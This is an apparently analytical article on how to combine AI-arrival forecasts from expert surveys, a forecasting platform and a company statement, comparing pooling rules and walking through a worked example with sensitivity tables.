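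The problem is far worse in surveys such as ESPAI, where a few very large answers dominate the mean. Even for a 50% chance of HLMI, the mean answer in 2023 was 1,310 years. The rule also fails when a curve never reaches the probability in question, as with LEAP's overall curve.

The statistical argument for averaging years is that it gives a narrower spread than averaging probabilities. Lichtendahl and colleagues proved this in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, along with the fact that both rules always give the same mean. In the example, the mean wait is 64 years under both rules, but the median is 19.8 years when probabilities are averaged and 40.7 when years are averaged. On forecasts of American growth and inflation, averaging quantiles (the equivalent of averaging years) was more accurate than averaging probabilities.

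Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, found the opposite in 49 studies of expert judgement. A standard calibration test rejected the averaged quantiles in 28 studies and the plain average of probabilities in 2. Averaging quantiles does worse because the combined range is only as wide as the average individual range, however far apart the experts are. Three experts who each give a ten-year range, in three different centuries, would get a combined range of ten years. In the AGI example, the averaged curve has the same relative spread as each source, although the sources' medians are up to 91 years apart. The geometric mean of odds has the same fault when the sources' curves share a shape, as they do here.

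The forecasters' own accuracy helps reconcile the two findings. Only 140 of the 530 experts in Cooke's studies would pass the calibration test individually, so the extra width of the plain average helped correct for their poor calibration. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (Taylor and Meng, 2023) reports mixed results in other fields. The two methods were about equally accurate for wave heights, and different studies favoured different methods for electricity prices. The paper proposes a method in between, with a setting that the analyst tunes on past forecasts. AGI forecasts have no record to tune it on, so the plain average is the better choice for them. Forecasters disagree by several decades, and the combined curve should show that uncertainty.

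### The median

The median takes the middle of the sources' probabilities at each year. In the example it always picks the middle source, because the three curves never cross. The analyst could equally take the middle of the sources' years at each probability, and Adamczewski believed that the two methods give the same curve but hadn't found a proof. With an odd number of sources and curves that rise steadily, the proof takes two lines:

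1. The median probability at year t is at least p exactly when more than half of the sources have F_i(t) ≥ p.
2. F_i(t) ≥ p means the same as T_i(p) ≤ t, so this happens exactly when more than half of the years T_i(p) are no later than t, which means that the median year for p is no later than t.

The two median curves are therefore the same, because one reaches p by year t exactly when the other does. This still holds when a source never reaches p, if the analyst counts its year as later than all others. Hora and colleagues published a result of this kind, which holds under certain conditions, in *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions*.

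With an even number of sources, the median probabilities and the median years can give different curves, because the usual median is halfway between the two middle values. With only the early and late sources, averaging the probabilities gives 41% by 2040, while averaging the years gives 6.6%. The difference is negligible for ESPAI's 1,714 respondents but can be large for four or six sources. Taking the lower of the two middle probabilities and the later of the two middle years makes the curves agree.

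A single extreme source can't pull the median to an extreme value, which makes the median safe for surveys. But it ignores how far the other sources are from the middle one. If the late source raised its probability for 2040 from 2% to 39%, the median would still be 40%. Medians for different periods also don't always add up. In the example, the median is 40% by 2040 and 80% by 2060, which implies 40% for the years in between, but the median of the three sources' own probabilities for those years is only 16%.

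Hora and colleagues also found that when experts are independent and well calibrated, the median is better calibrated than the average of their probabilities. The sources in an AGI comparison are neither independent nor known to be well calibrated, so this finding only weakly supports using the median.

### Extremizing

Extremizing is meant to correct the underconfidence in the coin example. When both people say 70%, the odds are 7/3, and raising them to the power 2.6 gives odds of 9, or the correct 90%. But if both had watched the same coin, 70% would already have been right. The correct power therefore depends on how much of the forecasters' evidence is separate.

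Satopää and colleagues found that powers between about 1.2 and 3.9 suited their geopolitical forecasts. Neyman and Roughgarden later derived a power of about 1.73 for large groups, which gives the best worst-case result if each extra forecaster adds less new information than the one before. Their proof concerns estimates of quantities rather than probabilities, and Neyman thinks the power should be chosen using data.

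A power fitted to a crowd's past forecasts may not suit its later ones. Metaculus users were clearly underconfident before 2020 and much better calibrated afterwards. One tester chose the power for each of about 200 later questions using the previous 100 questions, and found almost no advantage over the plain geometric mean.

Applied to a curve, extremizing with the standard formula leaves the median date where it was and squeezes everything else towards it. In the example, the power of 1.5 keeps 2049 as the median and cuts the gap between the 25% and 75% dates from 26 years to 17. It treats 50% as the neutral starting point, which makes sense for a coin but not for AGI by a particular year. Neyman and Roughgarden's version pushes the pooled forecast away from a chosen baseline instead:

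L* = L_0 + d · (L − L_0)

Here L is the logarithm of the pooled odds and L_0 the logarithm of the baseline odds. Extremizing the pooled 27.5% with d = 1.5 gives 18.9% if the baseline is 50%, but 31.8% if it is 20%. Nobody knows the right baseline for AGI, so an analyst who extremizes can't be sure of moving the forecast in the right direction. AGI forecasters also read much of the same material, which removes most of the reason to extremize.

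### What the rule did to ESPAI's dates

The 2023 survey shows how much the rule can matter. Grace and colleagues averaged the respondents' probabilities for HLMI and for FAOL separately. Adamczewski's reanalysis for AI Impacts took the median instead, and merged the two sets of answers with equal weight because it treated them as answers to two wordings of nearly the same question. In the combined forecast, the probability reaches 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103.

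The switch to the median happened at the same time as the merging of the answers, so the difference between the old and new dates doesn't show the effect of the median alone. To help separate the two effects, the third row of the table gives estimated dates for the merged answers under the old rule. With equal weights, the average curve for the merged answers is halfway between the average curves for the two sets of answers. The estimates use straight lines between the published points, so they could be a few years out.

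| Answers and rule | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, average | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, average | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both merged, average (estimated) | about 2037 | about 2080 | between 2110 and 2843 |
| Both merged, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The FAOL date of 2110 is Adamczewski's figure for the average, slightly earlier than the published 2116.

Merging the questions moves the 50% date about 33 years later than the HLMI date, and switching from the average to the median then moves it about seven years earlier. Adamczewski also reports that the new method gives nearly the same 50% dates as the old one when the questions are kept separate. The difference between 2047 and 2073 therefore comes almost entirely from whether the FAOL answers are counted.

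The median has a much larger effect on the ends of the curve. It moves the 20% date about 11 years later and brings the 80% date forward to 2103 from a point that could be centuries away. Adamczewski found the same pattern for HLMI, FAOL and all four occupations examined. The average rises early because a minority of respondents expect the milestone soon, and it levels off because another minority expect it extremely late or never. Neither group affects the median until it includes half of the respondents.

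*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a different survey of machine learning researchers, shows a similar effect with another kind of median. It fitted a gamma curve to each answer and took the medians of the fitted parameters, which gave a steeper curve than averaging the probabilities.

A steep median curve can give a misleading impression of confidence when respondents are split. For FAOL by 2080 or 2100, Adamczewski found one large group of respondents close to 0% and another close to 100%. The median of such answers can jump from a low to a high probability within a few decades as the answers of people in the middle rise. The reanalysis therefore shows the range of opinion beside the median. A quarter of respondents gave less than a 1% chance of full automation by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%.

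Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median improves on the average, and chose it mainly because the two ways of calculating it agree. When a survey is one of several sources in a pool, the average is the safer choice because it keeps the minority views at both ends, and the analyst can still report the median alongside it. Anyone who quotes 2073 should say that it comes from the same 2023 answers as 2047 and 2116, because readers could easily think that researchers had changed their minds.

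## A full worked comparison, and which choices move the answer

This example combines four real sources into one probability curve, then changes one choice at a time to show how much each affects the result. It illustrates the method and is not a new forecast. Several steps rest on judgement, and another analyst could reasonably choose differently.

The target milestone is AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This definition uses LEAP's conditions but omits the panel's vote on whether AGI exists.

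### The four sources

| Source | Date | Milestone | What it gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI researchers | October 2023 | HLMI | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2031, 50% by 2047, 80% by 2110 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, as agreed by most panelists | 80% before 2100; if so, 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, 75% by 2065 |
| Metaculus | July–October 2026 | First general AI system | 25% by 26 March 2028, 50% by 8 November 2030, 75% by October 2036 |
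| Anthropic | 6 March 2025 | Powerful AI | It "will be built during this Administration" |

The ESPAI points come from Grace and colleagues and from Tom Adamczewski's reanalysis for AI Impacts. AI Impacts ran a newer round in 2024, and anyone repeating this comparison should use those answers.

The platform figure is the Metaculus median of November 2030, recorded when about 1,900 people had forecast. Another copy of the question on Metaculus shows April 2030, but that reading is older. It lists only 1,499 forecasters and puts the 25% date in October 2026, so it must come from early 2025.

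The example uses Anthropic's advice to the White House as the lab leader forecast because Dario Amodei's essay gave only an earliest date, which is too vague to turn into a curve. The administration's term ends in January 2029, 3.9 years after Anthropic wrote the advice.

### Probabilities for each year

All dates below mean the end of the year, and "now" is the end of 2026. Between published points, the example draws straight lines.

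**ESPAI.** Linear interpolation between the 2031 and 2047 points gives a 27.5% chance by 2035. About 10% of the curve's probability falls in years that have already passed, so the corrected figure is (27.5 − 10) / 90, or 19%.

Multiplying LEAP's forecasts by the 80% chance that AGI comes before 2100 gives 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. A straight line from zero now to 20% in 2039 gives 14% by 2035. The true curve probably rises more slowly at first, so the early figures may be a little high.

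The published Metaculus points cover 2030 and 2035. After October 2036, the example uses the formula for leaders' statements, p / (1 − p) = (x / m)^b, with x counted from now. Fitting it to the last two points gives b = 1.18. As a check, the fitted curve puts 1.1% on the years after 2199, close to the 1.7% in the early 2025 copy. The example ignores the few months since the Metaculus and LEAP forecasts.

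**Anthropic.** In this example, "will" means an 80% chance, which gives odds of 4. With b = 2, the median falls 3.9 / 2 years after the statement, in early 2027. The resulting curve gives a 47% chance by now and a 90% chance by 2030. Since the milestone hasn't arrived, the corrected chance by 2030 is (90 − 47) / 53, or 81%.

| Corrected for age | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2040 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
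| ESPAI | 8% | 19% | 30% | 46% |
| LEAP | 6% | 14% | 22% | 40% |
| Metaculus | 51% | 72% | 82% | 90% |
| Anthropic | 81% | 94% | 97% | 99% |

A survey of Anthropic's staff offers a rough check on the last row. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked people how much of their own job AI could do by 2030. More than half of Anthropic's staff said at least 80%, compared with only 5% of US workers. Among the staff, 91% also expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

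If the typical employee were 81% sure of the target milestone, which covers every non-physical occupation, far more than a little over half would probably foresee AI doing most of their own job. A share of people isn't a probability, but the gap makes the Anthropic row look somewhat too early, at least as a guide to what insiders believe.

### Adjusting to the target and pooling

No published study measures the gap between these definitions and the target, so the example uses two modest guesses. It multiplies ESPAI's odds by 1.5, because HLMI also covers physical work and must cost less than people. A larger factor would be hard to justify, because researchers evidently didn't see physical work as the last obstacle. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, respondents expected AI to wire a house before it could write a publishable machine learning paper, and to replace surgeons before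 AI researchers.

It multiplies the Metaculus odds by two-thirds, because a system could pass the platform's tests and still fall short of professionals in much of their work. The robot test is a reason to raise the odds, so the cut is small.

The other two rows stay as they are. LEAP's dates include the time panelists would take to recognise AGI, which nobody has measured. Anthropic's "powerful AI" requires more skill than the target in some fields but has no price limit.

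For 2035, ESPAI's 19% equals odds of 0.235. Multiplying by 1.5 gives odds of 0.352, or a probability of 26%. The last row of the next table is the plain average of the four rows above it.

| Adjusted to the target | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2040 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI | 12% | 26% | 39% | 56% |
| LEAP | 6% | 14% | 22% | 40% |
| Metaculus | 41% | 63% | 75% | 86% |
| Anthropic | 81% | 94% | 97% | 99% |
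| **Pooled, equal weights** | **35%** | **49%** | **58%** | **70%** |

Unrounded, the pooled figures for 2035 and 2040 are 49.25% and 58.25%. A straight line between them reaches 50% five months after the end of 2035, so the pooled median is mid-2036.

### Changing one choice at a time

Each row below changes one choice and leaves the others alone. The order follows how far the median moves.

| Change | Pooled median | Shift in years | Chance by 2035 |
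|---|---|---|---|
| None | mid-2036 | – | 49% |
| Drop Anthropic's statement | early 2044 | 7.6 later | 34% |
| Use Metaculus's October 2025 forecast | mid-2039 | 3.2 later | 44% |
| Use ESPAI's FAOL answers instead of HLMI | mid-2039 | 3.1 later | 45% |
| Give Anthropic's curve a wider spread (b = 1) | mid-2038 | 2.2 later | 45% |
| Skip the correction for age | late 2034 | 1.5 earlier | 53% |
| Double the weight of Metaculus | mid-2035 | 1.0 earlier | 52% |
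| Use the geometric mean of odds | mid-2035 | 1.0 earlier | 53% |
| Double Anthropic's waiting time | mid-2037 | 1.0 later | 47% |
| Read Anthropic's "will" as 95% | end of 2035 | 0.4 earlier | 50% |
| Treat LEAP's conditional dates as unconditional | end of 2035 | 0.4 earlier | 50% |
| Read Anthropic's "will" as 70% | late 2036 | 0.3 later | 49% |
| Skip both definition adjustments | early 2036 | 0.3 earlier | 50% |

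Including or excluding Anthropic changes the answer more than twice as much as any other choice in the table. How we interpret Anthropic's "will" hardly matters, partly because a reading that puts more probability on early dates also loses more of it when we correct for the years that have passed.

Anthropic gave no spread around its date, but the choice of spread affects the result more than the verb in the company's forecast does. Doubling the time until Anthropic's date, in line with Todd's finding that company leaders' predictions tend to come true late, moves the pooled median by only a year.

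The second-largest shift comes from using an older forecast from the same platform question. In late October 2025, the Metaculus median was June 2033, and the middle half of the forecast ran from October 2028 to June 2045. After the corrections for age and definition, that forecast gives 22% by 2030, 40% by 2035 and 52% by 2040. Copying a year-old platform figure changes the answer about as much as switching to ESPAI's other milestone, and a reader is much less likely to notice it.

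For full automation of labour, the corrected and adjusted figures are 4%, 10%, 14% and 25%. ESPAI's other wording effect, the difference between respondents who gave years and those who gave probabilities, is smaller here. Stretching the HLMI curve to fit each half's median, 2040 or 2057, puts the pooled median between 2035 and 2037. This test is rough because the two halves' curves may also differ in shape.

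The definition adjustments seem harmless because they cancel out. Adjusting only ESPAI moves the median to mid-2035, and adjusting only Metaculus moves it to mid-2037. With different sources, the adjustments might all shift the median in the same direction.

Doubling Metaculus's weight has little effect on the median because its curve lies nearest the middle. Doubling LEAP's weight moves the median to 2040, and doubling Anthropic's moves it to early 2033. Changing a source's weight matters more the further that source is from the others, so testing only Metaculus would make the result look more stable than it is.

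The geometric mean of odds barely changes the median but makes the curve much steeper. It gives 29% by 2030 instead of 35%, and 83% by 2050 instead of 70%. The first difference matters for emergency preparations for 2030, and the second matters for pension planning. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) proposes matching the pooling rule to the situation and the stakes.

Skipping the correction for age moves the median by only a year and a half, but the pooled curve gives a plainly wrong 15% chance that the milestone has already arrived.

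Changing one choice at a time also understates the uncertainty. Dropping Anthropic and using FAOL moves the median to late 2050. Skipping the age correction and doubling the weight of Metaculus moves it to 2034. An analyst who wanted either date could get it by making two choices that look like technical details.

### What the pooled curve hides

After the adjustments, the medians are about 2028 for Anthropic, 2033 for Metaculus, 2047 for ESPAI and 2057 for LEAP. The pooled median of 2036 falls in the 14-year gap between Metaculus and ESPAI. No source is close to the pooled 49% chance by 2035 either. The two surveys give 14% and 26%, and the other two sources give 63% and 94%.

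The median, 2036, is also one of the less likely times for the milestone to arrive, because it falls between an early group of forecasts and a late one. The pooled curve rises by almost nine percentage points a year until the end of 2030, but by less than two a year from 2036 to 2040.

These two clusters make the pooled date unstable over time, even if no forecaster changes their mind. If 2030 ends without the milestone, updating the pooled curve to reflect that lowers the chance of arrival by 2035 from 49% to 22% and moves the median from 2036 to 2048. The sources that expected an early arrival lose the most weight, so Anthropic's share of the pool falls from 25% to 7% and LEAP's rises to 36%.

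If all four sources gave 35% by 2030 and 49% by 2035, their pooled curve would be the same today, and the correction would give the same 22%. But their weights would stay equal as the years passed, because their forecasts would be identical. With two clusters, whether the milestone arrives in the next four years will be evidence about which sources to trust.

Equal weighting is also less neutral than it looks, because the result depends on which sources are included. Two of the four forecasts here are early and two are late. Dropping LEAP would put the median in 2032, and dropping ESPAI would put it in 2033. Including a specialist team such as the AI Futures Project would add another early forecast, while a second academic survey would add another late one. The sources also overlap, because Metaculus users can read Anthropic's statements and both surveys.

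All four sources also predate METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic, which led Lifland and colleagues to forecast earlier dates. The pooled curve can't show how the surveyed experts or the Metaculus crowd would respond to the same evidence.

### How to report a pooled forecast

A single median is easy to quote but gives little information about a forecast. Adamczewski, writing for AI Impacts, recommends giving at least two points on the probability curve, such as the 20% and 80% dates, so that readers see a distribution instead of a single year.

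Adamczewski also checked which results from the 2023 survey other articles repeated. Of 20 articles citing it, seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, one gave both, and none gave only the much later FAOL date. People will repeat whichever figure is easiest to repeat and leave out the rest, so a report has to give the spread in the same sentence as its headline figure.

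Readers are unlikely to realize on their own how much researchers disagree. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 researchers how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI will arrive, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot". Yet in Adamczewski's merged answers, the middle half of the probabilities for HLMI by 2048 ranged from 1% to 60%.

A short report of this example could read as follows:

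In December 2026, an equal-weight average of four sources put the chance that AI will outperform strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work at 35% by 2030, about 50% by 2035 and 70% by 2050. For 2035, two surveys of experts give 14% and 26%, while a forecasting platform gives 63% and an AI company's statement gives 94%. Leaving out the company's statement lowers the 2035 average to 34%.

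The longer version should print both tables of yearly probabilities, each source's exact question and date, and the choices with their effects. It should mark which steps come from published figures and which are the analyst's guesses. Here the guesses are the two odds multipliers, the 80% probability assigned to "will", the spread of Anthropic's curve and the equal weights.

In the sensitivity table, several reasonable changes shift the estimated chance of AGI by 2035 three to five percentage points, and one shifts it 15, so the result should be rounded to "about 50%". The 49% figure should appear only in the working table, where readers need it to check the sums.

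When the sources split this clearly, it also helps to publish a curve for each group beside the pooled one. The surveys average 9% by 2030 and 20% by 2035, while the other two sources average 61% and 79%. A ministry can then check whether a plan works under both curves, which is often more useful than knowing whether it works under their average.
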